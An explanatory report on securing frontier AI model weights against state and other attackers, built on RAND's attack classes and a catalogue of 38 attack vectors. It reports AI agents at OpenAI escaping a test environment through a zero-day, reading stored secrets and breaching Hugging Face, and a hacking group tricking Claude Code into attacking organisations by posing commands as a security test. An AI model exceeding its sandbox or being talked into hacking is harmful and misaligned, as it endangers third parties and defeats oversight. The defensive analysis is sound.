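# Securing frontier AI model weights against state actors

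## What model weights are and what a thief gains

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns during training. Developers store them as files, and anyone who holds those files and knows the model's architecture (the plan of how its parts connect) can run the model. Weight security means keeping the files away from people who have no right to them. It draws on ordinary computer security, counter-intelligence and chip design. It mainly concerns frontier models, which are at least as capable as any that existed when they were made.

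Much of the vocabulary comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 security and AI experts about protecting weights. The hardest adversaries to stop are state actors, meaning intelligence and military services and the groups that work for them. Criminals, disloyal employees and AI models acting outside their instructions could reach the same files, and a defence against one of these adversaries often hinders the others. The defences are still incomplete. According to Daily Sabah (*OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*), the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. Daily Sabah adds that Reuters could not verify the claim.

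### What the files contain

A neural network passes data through layers of simple processing units. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight as the strength of one connection between two units. During training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. The final weights hold what the model has learned, such as grammar, chemistry and how to find flaws in software.

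The size of the files is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. Storing each weight in half a byte shrinks the same model to 500 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality, so a thief may not need to move the full-sized original. In 2024, RAND described frontier models as terabytes in size, relying on an outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, and expected them to grow. Developers seldom publish current figures.

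Size matters because a thief working over a network has to exfiltrate the weights, which means copying them out of the systems meant to hold them, for example from a company's server to a rented machine abroad. Sending terabytes takes time and shows up in traffic records, which RAND counts in the defender's favour. The architecture is much less information, and an engineer can memorise it.

### Where the copies sit

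A working model's weights exist in many copies, which makes them harder to guard than a single file. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first and largest stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Engineers save snapshots of the weights along the way in case the run fails. Other teams then load copies to refine, test and experiment on the model. The developer's staff may also use it before any customer does.

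Offering the model to the public creates still more copies of the weights. Customers reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send a request and receive an answer. The machines that run the model may be in several data centres, some of them owned by cloud companies. If a customer runs the model on its own premises, there is another copy in a building where the developer does not control physical access.

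A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker could try to get in. A second data centre adds its own administrators, network links and maintenance contractors to that surface. The most drastic way to shrink it is an air gap, the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside. To reach weights on an air-gapped server, an intruder has to get a person or a device into the room. A model that answers the public online cannot sit behind a complete air gap, and RAND treats the need to keep models available as one of the hard constraints on securing their weights.

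Encryption scrambles a file so that only the holder of a key can read it. This works well for weights on a disk or in transit, but the chip needs the unencrypted weights to run the model. It multiplies its representation of the text by them, layer after layer, to produce each fragment of an answer. On ordinary hardware, the unencrypted weights therefore stay in memory for as long as the service runs, and an attacker who controls the machine may be able to read them there.

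Confidential computing narrows this opening with hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated from the host machine during use. Industry and government experts consulted for Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, ranked its use for protecting weights and other key components fourth in importance among the field's tasks. (Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security products or services, an interest they disclose.)

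Machines must read the weights to run a model, but RAND observes that most uses don't require people to have free access to the full file. A researcher can send the model questions and receive answers through an interface that never exposes the weights. The developer can therefore let many people use the model while allowing very few to copy its weights.

### The thief's bargain

Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. *OpenAI και Anthropic*, Newsit's Greek account of the Financial Times report, says the strongest models cost billions and require vast computing infrastructure and specialised staff. It gives no breakdown, and the two figures may cover different expenses. Both are higher than the reported training costs RAND cited in 2024, which were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini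 Ultra.

The money buys computing power, data and years of research into how to train efficiently, and the weights are the product of all three. Anyone who wants to reproduce them honestly needs the same three things. According to RAND's analysis, a thief needs only the hardware for inference (running a finished model) and the model's architecture. The architecture is the easier of the two to get, because many employees know it and the structure of the weight files may reveal it.

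Running a model takes far fewer chips than the tens of thousands used to train it. Two terabytes of weights would fill the memory of 25 chips holding 80 gigabytes each, and a real installation needs more chips for working memory. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words).

A stolen model can still be expensive to run. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) that draft documents leaked from Anthropic in March 2026 described Claude Mythos, then unreleased, as very expensive to serve. A thief with few chips can also do only a limited amount of work with the model at once. That would be too little to launch a rival to ChatGPT, but it may be ample for an intelligence service that wants a few hundred copies searching for software flaws.

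The thief also gets the model without the product around it. Bengio and colleagues explain that ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access, and that developers write further software that lets a model plan and use tools. The thief has to rebuild whatever parts of this are useful. The thief also receives no updates, so the stolen model falls behind newer ones. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best openly published ones on prominent benchmarks. The value of a lead of some months depends on what the model can do in that time, and it could be very valuable to a state if the model finds exploitable flaws faster than defenders repair them.

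### Why the safeguards stay behind

Some of the safeguards developers use sit outside the model itself: filters that block dangerous requests, staff and software that watch for abuse, and bans on offending accounts. Developers apply these on their own machines. A thief runs the stolen copy elsewhere, so the developer can't block requests, monitor use or ban the thief.

Other safeguards lie in the weights themselves, because developers train their models to refuse certain requests. A thief who copies the weights gets these refusals too, but can remove them cheaply by resuming training with examples of the forbidden behaviour. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews the research on this. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing, using a technique that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original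 weights unchanged. Yang and colleagues needed roughly one hundred examples to get a comparable result, and Qi and colleagues found that even harmless additional training could weaken refusals. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and removing refusals from a current frontier model would cost more, but the cost would have to be about a million times higher to approach that of developing one.

A developer can limit what a thief gains by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and later training has less to bring back. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this resists harmful retraining ten times better than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful abilities. They also note that OpenAI used some similar protections in models it published in 2025, and reported that deliberately corrupted versions stayed below its threshold for high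 capability. But OpenAI prepared those models for release. A company that keeps its best model on its own servers can rely on filters and monitoring instead, which may leave the dangerous knowledge intact in the weights.

The owner also cannot take back a stolen copy of the weights. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability that went wrong, OpenAI's own agents (models that act on computer systems with little supervision) read 956 stored secrets in the company's internal systems, according to Axios in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The theft of a password or access key is serious, but the owner can issue a new one and the old one stops working. Stolen weights cannot be disabled this way because they run on any suitable hardware without connecting to the developer's servers, and training a successor leaves the old model as capable as before. When a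 model is on public download, hosting sites can remove the copies they hold, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misuse, but they cannot remove a secret copy in a government data centre.

### Sabotage, misuse and publication

Theft breaks the secrecy of the weights but leaves the original intact, whereas sabotage changes or destroys it. For instance, an attacker might corrupt the training data so that the finished model fails on a chosen signal. Gekker and colleagues' experts put both under their most important priority, a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. However, protecting against sabotage can make theft easier, because every spare backup kept in case the original is destroyed is another copy to steal.

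A criminal who asks a public chatbot for help with fraud is using the developer's copy of the model, so the developer can refuse, investigate or close the account. Public access can also be used for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers and copies capabilities but not the weights. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that American security agencies accuse China-based companies of distillation.

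Deliberate publication, like theft, can't be reversed. But the developer chooses to publish and can test the model first, and defenders and researchers get the weights along with everyone else. Weight security is for models that developers keep closed, because, as RAND concludes, guarding particular copies of a published model has no further value.

### The public record

RAND wrote in 2024 that a leading model had already leaked irretrievably at least once, and arguably twice. It cited press reports on Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and on a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had shared LLaMA with approved researchers, and within days a copy was circulating on a public file-sharing network. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

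According to these accounts, nobody had to break into either company. The leaks resemble what security staff call insider threat, meaning harm from someone with legitimate access, such as an engineer whom a foreign intelligence service pays to copy a file onto a drive.

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of a closed model's weights, though they noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

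The best-known incidents of the following year do not change that count. The Anthropic leak of March 2026 exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents because a default setting made uploaded files public, but The Decoder's report mentions no weights among them. In the July incident at OpenAI, AI agents escaped their test environment through a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor and the wider security community have not yet found or fixed. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the flaw was in the software that supplied the environment with program packages. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios reports that what they reached included production credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories, but it mentions no stolen frontier weights.

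Infosecurity Magazine, in *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations*, reports that Chinese state groups have targeted proprietary AI research and models, but it describes no successful theft of weights. The Financial Times report of December 2026 concerns how well two companies could resist an attack, and a low rating does not show that one has happened. The statement by Bengio and colleagues therefore still holds on the public evidence up to early December 2026.

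The absence of public reports of weight theft is better evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by states. A criminal gang that steals weights will probably try to sell them, publish them or demand a ransom, all of which draw attention. An intelligence service has good reason to keep the theft secret, and the victim may not notice it because the original files are still there. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 90% of criminal thefts but only 20% of state thefts would become public within a year. A year without public reports would then be a tenth as likely after a criminal theft as without one, which is strong evidence that no such theft took place. It would be 80% as likely after a state theft as without one, so it should barely change anyone's estimate of whether a state has stolen the weights.

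According to The Straits Times, in *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, Anthropic said that the assessments behind the Financial Times report came from RAND, which had no access to Anthropic's systems. Anthropic also said that it limits what it discloses about its controls to avoid helping attackers. This is a sensible policy for a company under attack, but it leaves outsiders with little evidence of whether weights have left a developer's network. The best evidence is the traffic and access logs, which stay with the developer and help only if they cover the route the thief took.

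## Which adversaries to plan for

Before a developer can protect its weights, it has to decide how strong an attack to prepare for. Good passwords and prompt software updates will stop a bored student but not an intelligence service that pays one of the company's engineers, and the measures that might stop such a service cost much more and slow down research. RAND's scale, the usual one for comparing attacks, sorts them into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) based on the people, time and money behind a single operation.

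| Class | RAND's title | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with general security skills, for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One person with general security skills, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | About 10 experienced security professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million |
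| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | About 100 people from several professions, for a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | About 1,000 experts, for years | Up to $1 billion |

### How to read the classes

The figures are rough limits on a continuous scale. The levels also differ in what attackers have before they start. An OC1 attacker has nothing, whereas an OC4 or OC5 operation can use state powers such as legal protection for its staff and access to telephone and internet traffic. The titles are only examples, and RAND goes by the definition when a title doesn't match it.

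OC3 is an especially mixed class that includes professional criminals, terrorists and disgruntled employees. An employee may have no budget or hacking skill but already has a badge and a password, so a company that keeps out every criminal gang in OC3 could still lose its weights to one of its own staff. RAND's estimates for each class describe whichever member is best at a given kind of attack.

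Each class of attacker can do everything that the classes below it can. An OC5 team will guess passwords like an amateur if that works, because it has no reason to risk a secret tool on an easy target. On harder tasks, the gap between classes is wide. In the press release for its study, RAND (2024) gave the example of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that a model runs on. Against a company with only basic security, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of success, and the most capable states more than 80%.

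RAND pairs each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5. For example, a system at SL3 is likely to thwart an OC3 operation. If the Financial Times was right in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, a capable intelligence service might be able to threaten their weights with a standard operation (OC4) rather than a top-priority one.

The classes describe operations, so the same state can fall into several of them. It can hire freelance hackers for a small job (OC3), give a regular unit a year to break into a company (OC4), or make that company one of its few top priorities (OC5). RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and notes that even the most advanced states seldom mount OC5 operations. A plan to "defend against China" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how much China would commit to stealing this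 particular model.

The budgets can be misleading because states reuse their tools. Suppose an intelligence service spends $50 million on a secret way into a common type of server and uses it against 100 targets. The average cost is $500,000 per target, but adding another target costs little more than staff time. RAND gives this as one reason assessments may underestimate the threat from states.

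The evidence is also thinnest for the most capable attackers. RAND's experts agreed more closely about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Many of the national-security experts said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Why China comes first

China dominates the public discussion of weight theft. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic were well below the security they needed against "a highly capable nation-state actor like China" (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). Arnold thinks it very likely that Chinese intelligence services are already targeting American AI companies (*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, 2025). He fears that espionage could help China reach human-level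 AI before the United States and gain a lasting military and economic advantage.

China has a stronger combination of motive and means than any other likely thief. Its government gives AI development high priority, and its companies train and serve their own large models. They have the chips to run a stolen model and engineers who could study it, adapt it and use it to improve the next Chinese model. China might also want to sabotage an American model, though it would have good reason not to if it hoped to steal the next version.

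RAND cites remarks by Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, that implied China has more than 175,000 hackers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Treasury Sanctions Company, Hacker Associated with Salt Typhoon* reports that in January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company for direct involvement in Salt Typhoon, a group that broke into the networks of several American telecommunications companies. The Treasury also sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a hacker it linked to China's Ministry of State Security and to a breach of Treasury systems.

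Some of this work is freelance. According to RTTNews' *US Imposes Sanctions On Chinese Hackers Who Sold Data From Sensitive Networks* (2025), American officials accused Yin and a data broker, Zhou Shuai, of stealing and selling data from critical infrastructure, and described them as hackers for hire. If that is right, the Chinese state could get stolen weights from an operation it didn't plan or pay for in advance.

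Nearly all of this evidence comes from American officials or from companies that sell security. The Straits Times reports that CrowdStrike, one such company, called China-affiliated hackers the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the year to June 2026. Sanctions and indictments are accusations, and Beijing routinely denies them. Still, they come from several investigations over many years, and it would be hard to explain them all if China were not a major hacking power. They are good evidence that China could attempt to steal weights, but much weaker evidence that it has done so.

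A developer in Shanghai or Paris that reasoned the same way would list American agencies among its adversaries. RAND's data on the scale of state hacking include the US Department of Defense's 2020 budget for cyber operations, which was at least $3.7 billion. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that when President Trump was asked about Chinese espionage in December 2026, he replied, "We spy on China, they spy on us".

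### The Ding case

Linwei Ding's theft from Google has the fullest court record of any theft of AI secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding, a Chinese software engineer at the company, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's custom AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The department's list of stolen material does not include model weights.

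While copying the files, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a start-up in China, and he later founded his own company there, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors also alleged that an intern used Ding's Google identification card several times to make it look as though he was at the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan.

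In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charge requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria found insufficient evidence of this and threw out all seven espionage counts on 20 August (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He upheld the theft convictions and on 1 September sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison.

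The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On 19 October the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, including MiraclePlus, a start-up investor it accused of funding Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, The Straits Times reports in *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

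As the case stands, the courts have found that Ding stole trade secrets while working with Chinese companies, but not that he meant to help the Chinese government. Descriptions of the case as proven state espionage are therefore out of date. The distinction matters less for planning than in court, because the documents left Google either way and the Chinese government could later get them from whoever holds them.

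### Other states

Whether a smaller state could use stolen weights depends partly on whether it can afford the chips to run them. A two-terabyte model might need 50 chips to run comfortably. At an illustrative rate of $3 per chip per hour, 50 chips would cost about $1.3 million a year. Most governments could afford this, as could a successful criminal gang.

A thief who rents chips risks detection, because the cloud company may notice what is running on its machines and investigators can ask for its records. A state that cannot buy advanced chips openly would have to smuggle them in or rent through front companies. It would also be far less able than China to use a stolen model across an economy.

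**Russia** would probably want weights for intelligence work, for its war in Ukraine and for finding software flaws. It might also want to sabotage models its opponents rely on. In February 2026 the United States sanctioned Operation Zero, a Russian company that trades in hacking tools. According to The National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*, American authorities say Operation Zero bought zero-days from Peter Williams, an Australian former general manager at a US defence contractor. The contractor's tools were meant only for the US government and certain allies. A buyer who can get such tools from an insider doesn't need a large research team to develop them.

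**North Korea** needs money, so it might sell a stolen model or use it to rob banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. RAND cites estimates that the country spends 10% to 20% of its military budget on cyber operations, or about $400 million to $800 million. The assumed cost of running a stolen model would be less than 1% of that.

North Koreans also apply for jobs under false identities. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean operators had used its model Claude to fraudulently get remote jobs at American technology companies, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. In the filing for its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic stated that people using false identities had sought jobs at the company itself and that it expected more to try. Anthropic names no country in the passage, which Constantin (2026) quotes in *AI labs hire from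 US intelligence to fight state espionage*. This report of past attempts is stronger evidence than the long list of possible risks usual in such filings, because a company can be liable for misleading investors about what has already happened. Even an impostor who only wants a salary has access to the company's systems, and a government could later use that access for other purposes.

**Iran** has less to gain commercially than China, and more obvious reasons to want a model for hacking or retaliation. American officials blamed it for a 2012 attack that wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, but Iran denied responsibility. Sabotaging a model would fit that record better than patiently copying one. Iran has also been a target, and RAND lists its nuclear programme among the heavily protected organisations that attackers have breached.

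The usual list of these four countries may be too short. On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI company. He had also searched internal documents for details of executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

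The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that prosecutors had charged him only under a law on recording, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. Nobody has shown that the Saudi government was involved. Developers should still ask which governments outside the usual list want their own AI industry.

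### Criminals, competitors and insiders

Criminal groups would sell stolen weights, threaten to publish them, or use the model for fraud and hacking, and they can rent enough chips to run it. They usually want money soon, so they tend to give up on a target that is much harder than the others, whereas a state may spend years on it. Terrorist groups are less skilled at stealing weights and would more likely get them from a thief who sold or published them. If a model can help design a weapon, a small group needs only a few answers from it, so the group could do great harm with very little computing power.

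A competitor could learn from stolen weights but would struggle to use them openly, because a lawsuit could expose the theft and destroy the company. It can learn more safely from documents and from what new employees remember. OpenAI and Apple have been in court over claims that employees took confidential files to new jobs, and xAI has made a similar claim. These disputes do not concern state espionage, but a state could recruit the same employees to take such files.

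An insider may leak model weights for money, for revenge, or because they believe everyone should have the model. Others act because someone has threatened them. A foreign government can supply both the money and the threat, so it makes little sense to plan for insiders and states as if they were always separate. OpenAI's employee training includes a scenario in which a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and turns out to be a spy.

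How much an insider can take depends on what the company lets staff see. According to NDTV, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told reporters that anyone there with access to its code could also see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

Some officials in the Trump administration regard employing Chinese nationals as the weak point. Checking nationality alone would have missed Williams, an Australian, and would not have singled out a Saudi engineer. AI companies would also lose many of their best researchers if they excluded Chinese nationals, since China supplies much of the world's top AI talent.

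The Financial Times described several spying cases on 24 November 2026. According to Albeu's *Sa u kushton spiunazhi gjigantëve të teknologjisë?*, an Albanian account of the cases, they included the recorder at OpenAI and a Russian whom the Justice Department had charged the week before. Prosecutors accuse him of trying to watch employees of Palantir, which supplies Ukraine with software, but no court has yet ruled on the charge.

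The other case involved Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for advanced AI. News organisations reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a former executive of a customer, and that American intelligence agencies suspected her of spying for China. He resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later, saying that senior levels of the US government had advised that his return posed no risk to national security. The suspicion about her is not evidence that he disclosed anything. The case matters for planning because a foreign intelligence service can exploit an executive's private life to gain access to a company, and ordinary computer security does not prevent that.

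### AI that automates hacking

RAND wrote its 2024 definitions in terms of people and months, but AI changes how much those people can do. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. According to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, the hackers got the model to comply by presenting their commands as harmless requests and the attack as a legitimate security test. The model then looked for valuable databases, wrote code to exploit their flaws, collected passwords and copied out data.

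Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese government "with high confidence". Independent agencies had not confirmed the attribution when Fox Business reported it, and the Chinese embassy called it "unfounded speculation".

If Anthropic's estimate is right, each human operator could do five to ten times as much work. An OC3 team of ten could match the labour of 50 to 100 people, close to the staff of an OC4 operation. It would still lack a state's legal protection, access to communications and ability to recruit or threaten employees. AI therefore helps the weaker classes of attacker most with work done on a computer.

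By the end of 2026 attackers no longer needed an account with an American AI company. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* reports that a Chinese engineer released the program that summer to help organisations test their defences, and that attackers then adapted it. In an alert on 13 November, the FBI said intruders had used Artex to automate everything from finding targets to copying out data. Gulf News reported that some of them gained administrator-level access in less than three hours, and that researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet.

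On 4 December the New York Times reported that hackers linked to China were suspected of using Artex against several US agencies. The different claims in the story have different support:

- An American official confirmed to the Associated Press that there had been a breach of an unclassified CIA system for analysing public information, and said that no classified material was involved.
- American officials told the New York Times that they suspected China-linked hackers of using Artex against an FBI crime database and Agriculture Department systems. Investigators had not established whether the hackers obtained particularly sensitive information.
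- Microsoft had separately found a China-aligned group using Artex against hundreds of organisations, but this does not show that the same group attacked the agencies.
- The FBI's November alert did not publicly connect Artex with these breaches or blame China for them. The Chinese embassy rejected the accusation as "politically motivated disinformation".

Artex works by trying many known flaws that the target has not yet patched. A company that patches quickly is less vulnerable to it, so the tool is weak evidence that ordinary attackers can now defeat a well-defended company. The July incident at OpenAI is more worrying because the agents used a zero-day, which fast patching would not have closed.

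Automation also allows more attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% for ten attempts and about 87% for 200. Real attempts are not independent, since one fix can block hundreds of them at once, so the true figure would be lower. But RAND's scores apply to a single operation, and a company that faces many has to allow for the higher combined risk.

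Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws, and they may do so before attackers exploit them, but a developer can't count on that. If AI doubled each attacker's output every year, a team of ten could do the work of 100 in a little over three years. A company that planned to stop criminals at their 2024 strength could meet its target on time and find that the criminals now belonged to a more capable class of attacker. The company should therefore plan for the strength that each actor will probably have while the model is still worth stealing, and revise the plan whenever a new model makes hacking noticeably easier.

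### Choosing the adversary

A company should decide which adversaries to plan for by starting with a particular model, because it may have one that no state would bother to steal and another that several would. A model that finds unknown software flaws better than almost any human specialist is an example of the second kind.

The developer first tests what the model could do for a thief. The testers should remove its refusals and connect it to hacking tools, since a competent thief would do both. They then compare the model with the best one that anyone can download. If the two are equally good at finding software flaws, a thief gains little by stealing the weights. The comparison also has to cover what an actor can get by paying for an account or distilling the model.

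The next step is to judge how attractive the model is to each actor, which depends on what the actor would gain, whether it could run the model, and the downsides of an attempt, including the risk of getting caught. The result is the highest class of operation that the actor would plausibly mount for this model. One reasonable set of judgements for the flaw-finding model follows.

| Actor | What it gains | Class to plan for | Harm if it succeeds |
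|---|---|---|---|
| China | Espionage on a large scale, and lessons for its own models | OC5 | Very high and long-lasting |
| Russia | New ways into government and military networks | OC4 or OC5 | Very high |
| North Korea | More theft of money, or a sale | OC3 or OC4 | High |
| Iran | Retaliation against companies and infrastructure | OC3 or OC4 | High |
| Criminal groups | Ransom and fraud | OC3 | High, and wider if they sell copies |
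| Insiders acting alone | Money, revenge or publication | OC3 | Low to very high, depending on who gets the copy |

The harm a theft would cause is a separate judgement from its likelihood. A criminal gang might do moderate damage with the model and then sell it to someone who does far more, so the developer has to consider the likely buyers as well as the thief. An idealistic employee who publishes the weights gives every actor in the table access to them. For a model that only answers questions about a shop's deliveries, the developer would probably need to plan only for attackers up to OC3, because states would gain nothing from stealing it and the harm would be mostly commercial.

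The developer then plans for the highest class among the actors whose success it considers unacceptable, which is OC5 for the flaw-finding model. It should also keep the weaker actors in the plan. Attackers in each class have the capabilities of the classes below, but a company can spend heavily on protection against exotic state attacks and still neglect the threat from a disgruntled employee.

The last step is to set the date by which protection must be in place. That is when the first valuable copy exists, which is during training and well before the public release. Arnold observes that secure data centres take years to build, while models improve within months. If the company expects to train the flaw-finding model in January 2028 and needs three years to build defences against OC5, it should have started in January 2025.

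A company in this position can postpone the model, keep it in fewer places with fewer users, or go ahead knowing that a determined state could probably steal it. The leading developers are close to the third option. According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and that no leading AI developer had reached the required level.

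## How attackers could reach the weights, and how likely each route is

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 study that introduced the OC classes, lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. It groups them into nine categories and estimates how likely each class of attacker is to succeed with each vector. Twelve of the 38 involve physical access or human intelligence (getting secrets through people), and several more run through suppliers.

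RAND found evidence that the great majority of the attack vectors on its list had been used against real systems. It included a few others because several experts knew of unpublished cases, or because most of the experts who commented thought a new technique was likely to work. The list covers only theft, so it leaves out sabotage such as poisoning the training data.

### What the scores mean

RAND scored each attack vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20% to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. For attacks that exploit flaws in machine-learning software, amateurs (OC1) score 1, lone professionals (OC2) score 2, criminal groups (OC3) and the next class up (OC4) both score 4, and top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) score 5. The biggest jump is from lone professionals, at 20% to 40%, to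 criminal groups, at 60% to 80%.

An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even when more steps remain. Taking over a laptop, for example, counts only if the laptop has useful access, such as a connection to the servers holding the weights. A score of 5 therefore doesn't mean the company has an 80% chance of losing its model.

RAND scores each vector for an attack on an average technology company at SL1, with ordinary commercial security such as two-factor authentication and fairly regular software updates. If a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes the company has that defence. A developer near SL3 should be harder to attack than the scores suggest.

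The scores also reflect whether an attacker would be willing to use a route. RAND thinks an army could seize a data centre without much difficulty, and soldiers entered data centres across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup. But a foreign state that did this would invite retaliation, which probably explains why military takeover scores only 1 for OC4 and 2 for OC5.

RAND based these numbers on consultation with 32 experts, whom it interviewed. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, six were national-security officials, and the rest were security specialists from industry, independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats. RAND asked them for estimates, showed them the draft scores, revised the scores in response and then held workshops where they could debate them in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate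 on the estimates they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND set the final scores by judging where opinion centred instead of calculating an average. It also overruled experts who called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

RAND's scores are informed opinions about how likely attacks are to succeed. Measuring how often they succeed would require a count of attempts against similar companies, including the ones that failed and the ones nobody noticed, and no such count exists. The score of 4 for bribery by an OC3 attacker, for example, means RAND thinks bribery would usually work.

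### The nine categories

The table lists all 38 attack vectors, each followed by its score for OC3 (criminal groups and insiders) and then its score for OC5.

| Category | Vectors, with scores for OC3 and OC5 |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Flaws that already have a patch (4, 5); reported flaws without a full patch (3, 5); individual zero-days (4, 5); access to zero-days at scale (2, 5) |
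| Using existing credentials | Deceiving staff (5, 5); guessing passwords (3, 4); finding exposed credentials (4, 5); expanding access already gained (5, 5) |
| Undermining access control | Weak encryption or authentication (2, 3); deliberate backdoors (1, 2); flaws in the code (2, 4); stealing a secret on which a protocol depends (2, 3) |
| Bypassing the main security system | Configuration mistakes (3, 3); less secure copies (3, 5); less secure ways to log in (2, 4) |
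| AI-specific attacks | Flaws in machine-learning software (4, 5); tampering with the machine-learning supply chain (4, 5); prompts that make a model run code (4, 4); model extraction (1, 3); distillation (2, 3) |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Crossing an air gap (2, 4); side channels (1, 3); eavesdropping (2, 5) |
| Physical access | Direct access to machines (3, 4); planted devices (4, 4); staff devices elsewhere (3, 5); defeating electronic locks and cameras (1, 5); breaking into secure hardware (1, 3); armed break-in (1, 4); military takeover (1, 2) |
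| Supply chain | Services and equipment (4, 5); outside code in the company's software (4, 5); vendors with access to information (2, 4) |
| Human intelligence | Bribery and cooperation (4, 5); extortion (4, 5); planted job candidates (1, 5); leverage over the organisation (1, 5); access approved by its leaders (2, 5) |

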